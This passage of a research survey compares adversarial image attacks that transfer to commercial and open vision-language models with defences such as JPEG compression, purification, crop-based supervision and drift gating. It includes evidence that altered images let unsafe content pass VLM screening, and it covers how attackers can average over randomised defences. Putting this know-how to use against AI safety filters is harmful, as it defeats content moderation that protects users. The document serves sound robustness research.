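Zhao and colleagues, who tested M-Attack-V2, count any score above 0.3 as a success, while the threshold is 0.5 in the tests of SAGA, O-Attack, PRAF-Attack and FRA-Attack, so M-Attack's 62% in the second row isn't evidence that those victims were easier to fool. The studies also used different models as judges. Kwak and colleagues used the open model gpt-oss-20b, Yuan and colleagues used GPT-4o, and Zhao and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol for the six victims in the table.

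Tests of M-Attack that use the same victim model and success threshold agree fairly well. On GPT-5.4, Nie et al. measured a 29% success rate, while Yuan et al. and Wang et al. both measured 23%. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, Nie et al. measured 43% and Yuan et al. measured 42%.

The two tests agree less on M-Attack-V2, which reached 76% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the test by Nie and colleagues and 63% in the test by Yuan and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues switched off M-Attack-V2's auxiliary images so that every attack had a single target image. This may explain part of the difference, but Wang and colleagues, who used the published settings, also measured only 65% on Claude 4.6.

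Results for some older attacks differ widely between papers. AdvDiffVLM, which uses an image generator, succeeded on 30% of images against Claude 4.6 in tests by Wang and colleagues, but on at most 1% against two Claude 4.6 models in tests by Yuan and colleagues. Wang and colleagues let it follow its own procedure instead of the common pixel limit, and its images had visible flaws. Another attack, SGHA-Attack, succeeded on at most 4% of images against six commercial VLMs in tests by Zhao and colleagues, who had to use the target image in place of generated pictures that SGHA-Attack's developers had not released. A very low success rate for a rival's attack may therefore reflect how the researchers ran it.

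The X-Transfer baseline in Kwak and colleagues' test has a different problem. Its average pixel change was 0.2026 on a scale from 0 to 1, but ε = 16 allows a maximum change of only 0.0627. Either X-Transfer ran without this limit, or the researchers compared its images with the wrong originals. Its success rate was at most 1% on every victim model, so a larger limit evidently didn't help it, but the result is not a valid measurement at ε = 16.

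### Some victims are much harder to fool than others

In the largest test, M-Attack's success rate ranged from 13% on Seed 2.0, a commercial model from ByteDance, to 74% on LLaVA-1.6. This 61-point range is wider than any new attack's average lead over M-Attack. O-Attack narrowed the gap between the two models to 47 points, with 49% on Seed 2.0 and 96% on LLaVA-1.6.

M-Attack also succeeded most often against LLaVA in Kwak and colleagues' test, and in Wang and colleagues' test it succeeded more often against LLaVA than against any other open model. LLaVA's image encoder is a CLIP model, as are M-Attack's surrogates, so the high rates are consistent with the idea that similar encoders make transfer easier.

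Small open models can be hard to attack. In Kwak and colleagues' test, M-Attack had its lowest success rate, 17%, on Gemma-3-4B, which is probably far smaller than any of the commercial models. Yuan and colleagues measured 19% on the larger Gemma-3-27B, but AttackVLM also succeeded on 16% of images there, compared with at most 1% on the other 11 models in the same tables. The judge may have counted some of Gemma's descriptions as successes for reasons unrelated to the attack, in which case most of M-Attack's 19% is not evidence of transfer.

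Larger models within a family aren't consistently harder to fool either. In Wang and colleagues' test, M-Attack succeeded 54% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 52% on the version with ten times as many parameters. Kwak and colleagues found the larger of two Qwen3-VL models slightly easier to fool, with a success rate of 57% compared with 52%. Yuan and colleagues tested two smaller Qwen3-VL models and found the larger one harder to fool, with 53% compared with 60%. This is plausible because enlarging a VLM often means enlarging the language model, while the attack acts on the image encoder.

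### M-Attack on older and newer models

M-Attack fooled GPT-4o on 95% of images in 2025 but GPT-6 Astra on only 40% in 2026. On Anthropic's models, its success rate rose from 29% on Claude 3.5 to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. All four figures come from tests with 100 image pairs and a threshold of 0.3.

Zhao and colleagues changed their protocol between the earlier and later tests. They used GPT-4o to judge the older models' descriptions and GPT-6.1 Sol to judge the newer models'. They also set the older models to give the most predictable answer but left the newer ones on their default random sampling. The exact size of either change in attack success is therefore uncertain.

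A stricter judge could account for OpenAI's lower figure, but it would have lowered Anthropic's too. The share of descriptions that matched at least half of the keywords also moved in opposite directions, falling from 54% on GPT-4o to 34% on GPT-6 Astra and rising from 18% on Claude 3.5 to 71% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The protocol alone can't easily explain both changes.

Some tests include an older and a newer model from the same company, which avoids much of this problem. The next table gives M-Attack's ASR on these models, measured on 1,000 image pairs at a threshold of 0.5.

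| Test | Older victim | ASR | Newer victim | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 68% | GPT-5.4 | 23% |
| Yuan and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 24% | GPT-5.4 | 23% |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 | 44% | Gemini 3.1 | 28% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43% | Gemini 3 Flash | 27% |
| Wang and colleagues | Claude 4.6 | 44% | Claude 4.7 | 53% |

OpenAI's and Google's models became harder to fool over these versions, while Anthropic's became easier. The direction can change even within one company. M-Attack fooled Gemini 3.8 Flash on 72% of 1,000 pairs in Zhao and colleagues' test, but their lower threshold makes this figure hard to compare with the 27% for Gemini 3 Flash.

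Wang and colleagues conclude that updating a model doesn't guarantee better robustness. The results support this and give no reason to expect a general trend towards robustness. They also don't show that any company changed its models' defences. A transfer rate depends partly on how closely the victim resembles the surrogates. The rate on GPT-6 Astra was 40%, for example, but M-Attack-V2 reached 73% on the same model with a more varied set of surrogates. A company can therefore raise or lower the rate by switching encoders for unrelated reasons.

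### Raising the threshold

Kwak and colleagues measured attack success at four thresholds on four VLMs. On GPT-5 mini, they report a success rate for M-Attack of 24% at a threshold of 0.3 but 35% at 0.5, which is impossible because every score above 0.5 is also above 0.3. The 24% is probably the mistake. M-Attack matched at least half of the keywords for 51% of images on GPT-5 mini, about as often as on the other three models, where its success rate at 0.3 was between 54% and 64%.

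The table therefore averages only the other three models, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Threshold | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | SAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 59% | 60% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 41% | 52% |
| 0.7 | 28% | 29% | 38% |
| 0.8 | 14% | 15% | 21% |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.8 lowers each attack's success rate by 45 to 50 percentage points, while the gap between M-Attack and SAGA is never more than 12. A paper can therefore report a rate of 59% or 14% for the same images, depending on the threshold. The ranking is more stable than the rates, as SAGA's lead stays at 11 or 12 points up to a threshold of 0.7 and falls to 7 at 0.8, where all three attacks seldom succeed.

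Nie and colleagues compared O-Attack and FOA-Attack on 19 VLMs and extended the range of success thresholds to 0.9. O-Attack had the higher success rate over most of the range, but many of the rates approached zero at the strictest thresholds. The attacked models therefore rarely described the altered image in the same way as the target.

Some of the examples fall between failure and a perfect match. One altered image started as a photograph of a motorboat and had a picture of sheep in a field as its target. Nearly all of the 19 VLMs mentioned sheep, but many placed them in a truck, trailer or bus, and some mentioned a Yamaha logo or a boat on the roof. Another image started as a toy fire engine and had geese as its target, and many descriptions placed the geese next to a colourful dock. Because the judge is instructed to ignore fine detail, such descriptions can count as successes even though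 the victim model still reports parts of the source image.

Some VLMs' descriptions mentioned that the image looked odd. Seed 2.0 described the sheep picture as a surreal edit and a marina scene as distorted and glitched, but it still named the sheep and the boats. Such remarks may slightly lower its similarity scores, which could explain part of its apparent robustness.

The keyword rate also depends on who picks the keywords. Zhao and colleagues had people label 100 targets and used GPT-6 Astra to label 900 more. As a check, they also had GPT-6 Astra label the first 100. The two sets of keywords gave the same result for 87% to 93% of images, depending on how many keywords had to match. Agreement was 93% when all keywords had to match, partly because few descriptions met that requirement with either set. The overall rates differed by up to nine points, which is as large as many of the gains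 that papers report.

### What 100 image pairs can show

If an attack succeeds on 60 of 100 randomly chosen pairs, the standard error is

√(0.6 · 0.4 / 100) = 0.049, or about 5 percentage points.

The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors on each side, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. With 1,000 pairs, the range shrinks to about three points on each side.

Comparing two attacks on the same images can be more precise than comparing them on different images, because images on which both succeed or both fail don't affect the difference. Suppose one attack alone succeeds on 15 of 100 images and the other alone succeeds on 5. The difference is 10 points, with a standard error of about 4.4. If the two attacks had used different images and reached 70% and 60%, the standard error would be 6.7. Papers rarely report how many images only one attack succeeded on,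 so readers usually can't do this calculation.

Zhao and colleagues repeated their main 100-pair comparison with 1,000 pairs on five of the six commercial victim models.

| Victim | M-Attack, 100 pairs | M-Attack, 1,000 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 100 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 28% | 60% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 26% | 61% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 32% | 76% | 61% |
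| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 87% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 72% | 95% | 88% |

Nine of the ten rates fell, most likely because the 100 pairs were easier than average. Every victim received images from the same pairs, so an easy selection raises all the results together, and adding more victims does not correct this.

GPT-6 Luna was the hardest of the three GPT-6 models for M-Attack with 100 pairs, but the easiest with 1,000. M-Attack-V2's lead over M-Attack on that model fell from 52 points to 29, while its lead grew slightly on the other two, to 25 points on GPT-6 Astra and 26 on GPT-6.1 Sol. M-Attack-V2 was therefore still the stronger attack on all three models.

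The sampling of images can't explain every discrepancy. For example, M-Attack-V2 scored 76%, 72% and 58% on GPT-6 Luna with the same main settings. Randomness in the victim model's responses, newly generated adversarial images or changes to the commercial service could all contribute. Repeating each query several times would show how much of the difference comes from the randomness in responses.

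### Reasoning does not help much

Many commercial VLMs can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. A model that examines an image for longer might notice, for example, that the visible camera conflicts with the street scene the attack has added.

Yuan and colleagues tested three commercial VLMs with and without reasoning, on the same 1,000 image pairs.

| Victim | M-Attack, no reasoning | M-Attack, reasoning | FRA-Attack, no reasoning | FRA-Attack, reasoning |
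|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 23.4% | 23.0% | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.2% | 45.6% | 76.8% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.8% | 26.8% | 50.8% | 51.0% |

Reasoning lowered both rates slightly on Claude Opus 4.6 and made almost no difference on the other two. Across all four attacks tested, every change was less than four points. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the attack changes what the model perceives before reasoning begins, so more reasoning still relies on the same false evidence.

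Results at different levels of reasoning effort are consistent with this. Zhao and colleagues ran GPT-5 at low, medium and high effort. M-Attack succeeded on 98%, 96% and 93% of 100 images, and M-Attack-V2 on 100%, 96% and 99%. For M-Attack, the share of descriptions that matched at least a quarter of the keywords also fell, from 89% to 80%. These declines are too small to make reasoning a useful defence.

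Nie and colleagues found that O-Attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% at high effort, and they warn that reasoning can amplify the effect. The rates are whole numbers, so the test probably used 100 images, and with that few a six-point difference could easily be due to chance. Their conclusion that more reasoning is not a reliable defence is much better supported.

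OpenAI's o3 can also enlarge parts of an image while it reasons, but M-Attack-V2 still succeeded against it on 98% of images. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, o3 marked the centre as uncertain and zoomed in on it, but its final answer stayed close to the target. Enlarging a region may be a poor way to expose this attack, since M-Attack-V2 optimises its changes to resemble the target in enlarged crops.

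### Smaller pixel changes

At ε = 16, attacks succeed so often on some victim models that the success rate no longer distinguishes between those models or between attacks. The differences are clearer at smaller limits. The next table gives the ASR that Zhao and colleagues measured on four commercial VLMs with 100 image pairs.

| Victim | M-Attack, ε = 4 | M-Attack, ε = 8 | M-Attack, ε = 16 | M-Attack-V2, ε = 4 | M-Attack-V2, ε = 8 | M-Attack-V2, ε = 16 |
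|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8% | 18% | 40% | 20% | 51% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6% | 12% | 24% | 19% | 49% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9% | 47% | 88% | 20% | 69% | 94% |
| Grok 4.7 | 24% | 75% | 95% | 57% | 98% | 100% |

At ε = 16, M-Attack-V2 almost always fools Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, but it fools GPT-6.1 Sol much less often. At ε = 4, it still fools Grok on more than half of the images, but Gemini and GPT-6.1 Sol on only a fifth. A ranking of models by robustness at ε = 16 is therefore a poor guide to which of them would resist the least visible changes.

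Nie and colleagues averaged attack success rates over six commercial VLMs, using a threshold of 0.5. M-Attack reached 12% at ε = 8, 30% at ε = 12 and 40% at ε = 16, while O-Attack reached 48%, 67% and 81%. O-Attack at ε = 12 was almost as successful as M-Attack-V2 at ε = 16 (67% compared with 69%). Halving the limit from 16 to 8 eliminated about 40% of O-Attack's successes and more than two thirds of M-Attack's.

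Smaller perturbations are harder for people to notice. Zhao and colleagues mixed 25 images altered by M-Attack-V2 with 25 originals and asked people to label each one. People recognised 42% of the altered images at ε = 16 and 27% at ε = 8. They mislabelled 2% of the originals as altered at ε = 16 and 7% at ε = 8. These people were looking for changes, so someone glancing at a picture would presumably notice fewer.

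### Other questions and other pictures

Most tests ask the victim for a one-sentence description, but people also ask VLMs specific questions. Nie and colleagues altered 300 pictures and asked six commercial VLMs questions about the originals. Average accuracy was 61% on the unaltered pictures, 29% after M-Attack and 16% after O-Attack. Any wrong answer counts as a success for the attack, whether or not it matches the target, which is partly why M-Attack looks more successful here than in the description test.

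An image change that affects the encoder should work with many questions, because in the common design the encoder processes the image separately from the question. Attacks optimised through a complete VLM can depend more on the prompt, so CroPA, a 2024 attack, varies the prompt during optimisation. *Revisiting CroPA* (Mittal, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reproduced its main result, that varying the prompt makes an altered image work with more prompts. This transfer to new prompts is a much weaker achievement than transfer to an unknown model.

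Attack success matters most when a VLM screens images for harmful content. Nie and colleagues tested O-Attack on images from four categories of unsafe content. GPT-5.5 recognised 76% of the unaltered images as unsafe, but only 9% of the altered ones. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 66% to 1%. In the published examples, the models justified their decisions by describing a harmless scene. A service that relies on a single VLM to screen uploads would miss almost all images altered this way.

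The type of source picture can also affect transfer. Zhao and colleagues replaced the usual photographs with chest X-rays and aerial pictures, and kept the targets the same. On Claude 3.7, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 83% of the X-rays, 73% of the aerial pictures and 67% of the ordinary photographs, while M-Attack succeeded on 31%, 48% and 37%, respectively. On GPT-4o, both attacks succeeded on at least 92% of the X-rays and of the aerial pictures. M-Attack-V2 may do better on pictures with few distinct objects because they contain less evidence for the original description, but M-Attack's lower rate on X-rays doesn't fit this explanation.

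### When attacks fail to transfer

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) report a large negative result that contrasts with the high success rates in this field. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, they studied images meant to make a VLM comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. They optimised each image through complete open VLMs, including the language model, and tested it on others, using more than 40 VLMs in total.

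The images worked on the VLMs they were built for, but hardly ever on any others. Using several VLMs at once did not solve the problem, and neither did choosing a victim with the same image encoder or the same language model. Partial transfer occurred only between near copies, such as two stages of the same model's training or two models with slightly different training data. An ensemble of many VLMs that closely resembled the victim did better.

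Schaeffer and colleagues found that sharing an encoder made no difference to attack transfer, yet attacks built entirely on encoders can fool GPT-4o. One likely reason is that the attacks optimise different things. M-Attack and its successors make the encoder's output for the altered image resemble its output for a real picture, such as one of a dog on a lawn. Every useful VLM has learned to recognise dogs on lawns, whatever numbers it uses to represent them, so the target has a meaning that the surrogates and the victim share.

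An attack through a whole VLM raises the probability of certain words. Its gradient passes back through the language model and the projector, so the optimiser can find encoder outputs that no natural picture would produce but that trigger those words in this model. Another VLM may use the same encoder with a separately trained projector. That projector converts the same encoder output into different inputs for the language model, and these need not trigger those words.

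The two kinds of attack also differ in difficulty. An encoder-matching image only needs the VLM to describe what it detects, as it normally does, but an image meant to elicit harmful answers must overcome the model's training to refuse. The description tests also give credit for a partial match, while a refusal counts as a failure.

AttackVLM's failures show, though, that encoder matching is not enough by itself. When Yuan and colleagues used CLIP ViT-B/16 as the only surrogate, M-Attack also succeeded on no more than 2% of images on the three commercial VLMs they tested, despite its random crops. FRA-Attack reached 6% to 23% under the same condition. A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that the victim is robust, because the attack may have used too few or unsuitable surrogates.

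It is still unclear how much of the contrast comes from what the gradient passes through and how much from the attack's goal. Researchers could test this by giving both kinds of attack the same harmless target description, ε and random crops, and optimising one through encoders and the other through complete VLMs. If the whole-VLM attack still failed to transfer, refusal training could not be the reason.

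## When the receiving system transforms the image

An attacker chooses the transformations used to build an adversarial image, but not the ones the receiving system later applies to it. Some of the system's transformations are routine, such as resizing, and others are defences meant to destroy adversarial patterns.

### Between upload and encoder

A service may compress an uploaded image and must then fit it to the model's encoder. *Structure-Guided Visual Perturbation Neutralization for LVLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes VLMs with a fixed resolution, such as LLaVA, from those with a dynamic resolution, such as Qwen-VL. Fixed-resolution models always produce the same number of patches, while in dynamic-resolution models the number depends on the size of the image. If the patches don't fit the image exactly, padding fills the gap at the edges. Some VLMs also cut a large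 picture into tiles and encode each tile separately.

Resizing does little harm to attacks that use random crops. Kwak and colleagues built their images at a width of 224 pixels. LLaVA-1.5 enlarges them to 336, so each of its patches is about 9 original pixels across instead of 14. M-Attack's crops already magnify the image by up to 1.4 times, and the attack succeeded on 62% of images against LLaVA-1.5. Tiling should also do little harm, because a tile is in effect a crop. Success rates on commercial VLMs already include the effects of whatever processing the service applies to every upload.

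### What compression and blur remove

JPEG compression cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, expresses each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, and rounds the strength of every pattern. It rounds fine patterns more coarsely than broad ones. At quality 75, the standard table for brightness uses rounding steps of 8 for the broadest pattern and 50 for the finest.

M-Attack's pixel changes have a root mean square of about 9. If they were spread evenly over the 64 patterns, each pattern would also have a typical strength of about 9. In a flat part of the picture, rounding to multiples of 50 would nearly always reduce the finest pattern to zero, while much of the broadest pattern would remain. Blur averages neighbouring pixels, so it also weakens fine patterns most.

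Random crops don't prepare an attack for blur. When the image and the surrogate's input are both 224 pixels wide, a crop keeps fine detail at its original size or enlarges it. The optimiser can therefore rely on differences between neighbouring pixels that blur would remove.

Surviving a new transformation t is also different from transferring to a new encoder f. Athalye and colleagues' printed turtle survived changes of angle and light, but they built it for the classifier they tested it on. Conversely, an image can fool many VLMs but stop working once someone blurs it.

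### Compression and purification

Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 on images preprocessed with either JPEG compression at quality 75 or DiffPure. DiffPure adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. The setting t controls the amount of noise. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

| Preprocessing | Attack | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
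|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 75 | M-Attack | 91% | 34% | 76% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | M-Attack-V2 | 97% | 68% | 82% |
| DiffPure, t = 25 | M-Attack | 43% | 10% | 32% |
| DiffPure, t = 25 | M-Attack-V2 | 72% | 20% | 56% |
| DiffPure, t = 75 | M-Attack | 4% | 2% | 5% |
| DiffPure, t = 75 | M-Attack-V2 | 7% | 6% | 8% |

Zhao and colleagues write that JPEG compression substantially weakens earlier attacks, but it lowered M-Attack's rates by only 3 to 7 points from their undefended levels. The largest drop was 15 points, for M-Attack-V2 on Gemini 2.5. The fine patterns that JPEG removes evidently contribute little to either attack.

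DiffPure works much better. At t = 75 it stops nearly all the attacks, but Zhao and colleagues note that purification then comes close to generating the image from scratch. The test did not measure how many correct details of ordinary photographs this destroys, which a service would need to know.

### Crops fail against an attack built on crops

*VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the kind of transformation matters. This defence makes ten altered copies of an image and compares their encoder embeddings with the original's. If the embeddings are similar enough, VALD returns the VLM's ordinary answer. Otherwise, the VLM describes the original and all the copies. If the descriptions also disagree, a separate language model merges what they have in common into one description.

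The next table shows how closely the final descriptions match the true captions when LLaVA-1.5 is the victim. Higher scores are better for the defender.

| Transformation in the defence | Unaltered images | AttackVLM | M-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.722 | 0.268 | 0.360 |
| Large random crops | 0.722 | 0.716 | 0.359 |
| Masking of pixels | 0.726 | 0.694 | 0.687 |
| Blur | 0.723 | 0.718 | 0.707 |
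| Mixture, including JPEG | 0.723 | 0.716 | 0.673 |

Cropping almost completely undoes AttackVLM but has no effect on M-Attack, which optimises such crops to resemble the target. M-Attack's images may pass VALD's first check because all their large crops have similar embeddings. VALD would then return the undefended answer, which would explain why the scores with and without cropping are almost identical. Blur, which M-Attack does not use in its optimisation, recovers nearly all of the score lost to the attack.

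The complete defence flagged between 95.5% and 99.7% of M-Attack's images on three small VLMs, and 4% to 7% of the unaltered ones. A false alarm mainly causes delay. A description takes 1.8 seconds without the defence, 1.9 if the image passes the first check, and up to 22.9 if it goes through every stage. About 95% of unaltered images pass the first check, so they take roughly three seconds on average.

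### Partial-perception supervision

*A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* separates defences that transform the image beforehand from those that change how the VLM arrives at its response. A simple defence of the second kind queries the VLM with several randomised views of the image and takes a majority vote on the answers. Views that leave out part of the scene can make answers about ordinary images worse.

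*Defending LVLMs Against Vision Attacks Through Partial-Perception Supervision* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses partial views of the image only as advice for the VLM's final answer. Its method, DPS, makes three crops: a centre crop at half the original size, a crop from a random place at a quarter to a half of the original size, and a crop around the main objects, which the VLM selects. The VLM answers the question for each crop, then receives the full image with those answers and gives a final answer.

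This relies on the VLM being less confident about attacked images than about clean ones. Zhou and colleagues measure confidence by how little the answers vary when they put different phrases before the question. In their examples, a false hint did not change the VLM's answer about a clean image, but easily changed its answer about an attacked one. Telling the VLM that it might be under attack did not help, but a correct hint did, and the crops are meant to supply such hints.

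Zhou and colleagues tested DPS on images that had already misled the VLM, most of them through misleading text in the picture. DPS lowered the attack success rate from nearly 100% to 31% on Qwen-VL-Plus and to 39% on both GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. On MM-Vet, a general VLM benchmark, models with DPS scored about the same as undefended models or slightly worse, while majority voting lowered scores noticeably more. DPS requires several VLM queries per question instead of one, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't help if cropping doesn't remove the attack.

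### SAGA's defence tests

For that reason, M-Attack and its successors are a hard case for DPS. Kwak and colleagues tested three of these attacks on Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini. Without a defence, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged about 39% for M-Attack, 40% for FOA-Attack and 49% for SAGA. They then added expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises the image over randomly transformed copies. The table gives the average ASR without and with EOT.

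| Defence | M-Attack | with EOT | FOA-Attack | with EOT | SAGA | with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 38% | 38% | 40% | 46% | 45% | 53% |
| Gaussian blur | 35% | 35% | 36% | 46% | 41% | 51% |
| DPS | 21% | 22% | 22% | 34% | 24% | 37% |

DPS roughly halves the success of all three attacks, although large crops had no effect on M-Attack in the VALD test. This may be because some of DPS's crops are smaller than half the picture, and M-Attack never optimises crops that small. These figures measure only how close the answer is to the attacker's target, so they don't show how often DPS restored a correct description.

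Blur was much less effective in Kwak and colleagues' tests than in VALD. Their blur may have been weaker, but they don't report its strength or the JPEG quality. VALD also merges descriptions of several copies of the image, while a plain blur filter gives the VLM only one copy to describe.

The paper concludes that EOT substantially improves every attack, but M-Attack gained at most one point on average, while FOA-Attack and SAGA gained 6 to 13 points. It is unclear why FOA-Attack benefits much more than M-Attack, since both use the same random crops.

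With EOT, these two attacks succeeded more often after JPEG compression than they had without EOT on undefended models. Some of the gain must therefore come from better transfer in general, not from resistance to compression. Running the EOT versions on undefended VLMs would have separated the two effects.

### Strong noise and drift gating

The defender can also add random noise. In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) studied this for CLIP used as a classifier, which picks the class name whose embedding is closest to the image's. They did not test full VLMs that write descriptions. They averaged accuracy over eight image datasets and attacked CLIP directly with ε = 4, so the attack did not have to transfer.

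CLIP classified 76.1% of clean images correctly and almost none of the attacked ones. Adding noise of up to 4 levels per pixel, the same size as the attack, gave no useful protection. Noise of up to 48 levels raised accuracy on attacked images to 60.5% but lowered accuracy on clean images to about 65.5%, as calculated from the reported average.

To avoid that cost, Malik and colleagues apply a defence only when an image seems suspicious. They add noise once and measure how far the embedding moves:

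drift = ‖f(x) − f(x + noise)‖.

With weak noise, attacked images drift slightly less than clean ones, an effect earlier work called false stability. With strong noise, they drift more. The proposed explanation is that an attack moves an image's embedding into a small, fragile region away from the embeddings of natural images. Weak noise leaves it there, while strong noise pushes it out and back towards those of noisy clean images. In two versions of CLIP trained on adversarial images, the difference in drift largely disappeared, so the method doesn't work on those models.

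Drift gating uses a probe of up to 24 levels and activates the defence if the drift exceeds 0.85. About 90% of clean images stay below this limit and get CLIP's ordinary answer. The gate needs only one extra pass through the encoder. Malik and colleagues combined the gate with two existing defences. Test-time counterattack (TTC) alters the image to move its embedding away from its current position. Anchor-guided movement (AOM) moves the embedding towards the average embedding of ten noisy copies and, in this case, past it.

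| Defence | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 0.01% |
| TTC with its original weak-noise gate | 61.7% | 69.7% |
| TTC with drift gating | 73.2% | 69.6% |
| AOM on every image | 55.2% | 73.9% |
| AOM with drift gating | 72.9% | 72.6% |

Gating recovers most of the lost clean accuracy and only slightly reduces accuracy on attacked images. The researchers chose the limit of 0.85 using the same eight datasets, so these results somewhat favour the gate, but it also helped on ImageNet and four of its variants.

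The gate may not detect M-Attack's images, because M-Attack already optimises over random views, which may make its embeddings more stable. VALD's first check, also a drift test, caught nearly all of these images, but it used a mixture of transformations. A drift test probably needs to use a transformation that the attack did not train on.

### An attacker who expects the defence

The more finely tuned a perturbation is, the more easily a defence can disrupt it. Zhang and colleagues' filter, SIGN, replaces only 0.5% of pixels with the average of their neighbours, or about 250 pixels in a 224 × 224 image. It picks pixels that differ from their surroundings and lie where the encoder usually responds strongly. SIGN stopped more than 87% of attacks on six open VLMs and took 0.16 seconds per image. The attacks included an extension of CroPA, which optimises through a complete VLM, but did not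 include M-Attack. M-Attack changes pixels across the whole image, and SIGN would leave 99.5% of them unchanged.

In most of these tests, the attacker made the images without knowing about the defence. This can make a random defence look better than it is, because an attacker who knows the range of possible transformations can average over it in advance, even without knowing which one will be applied. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* did this against randomised classifiers. A wider range still makes the attack harder at a fixed ε, but stronger transformations also remove more of the real picture.

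Kadvil and colleagues mix several transformations because an attacker can prepare for a single one, as M-Attack does for crops. The mixture scores lower against M-Attack than blur alone (0.673 compared with 0.707), which may be a reasonable trade-off for generality. However, they did not test it against an attack optimised over the same mixture.

Malik and colleagues argue that attacks designed without knowledge of the defence are an appropriate test, because the gate uses noise only to detect an attack and the defences work on the original image. This doesn't follow, since an attacker can try to evade a detector too. They did test an attack that averages gradients over random copies, and it lowered the average of clean and attacked accuracy by 1 to 3 points. A stricter test would also optimise the attack to keep the drift below 0.85.

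Random defences have a further weakness if someone can submit the same image repeatedly. If an image succeeds 20% of the time and each transformation is drawn independently, the probability that it succeeds at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. An ASR of 20% could also mean that a fifth of the images always succeed and the rest never do, in which case resubmitting an image doesn't help. The average is the same in both cases, so tests of random defences should submit each image several times.
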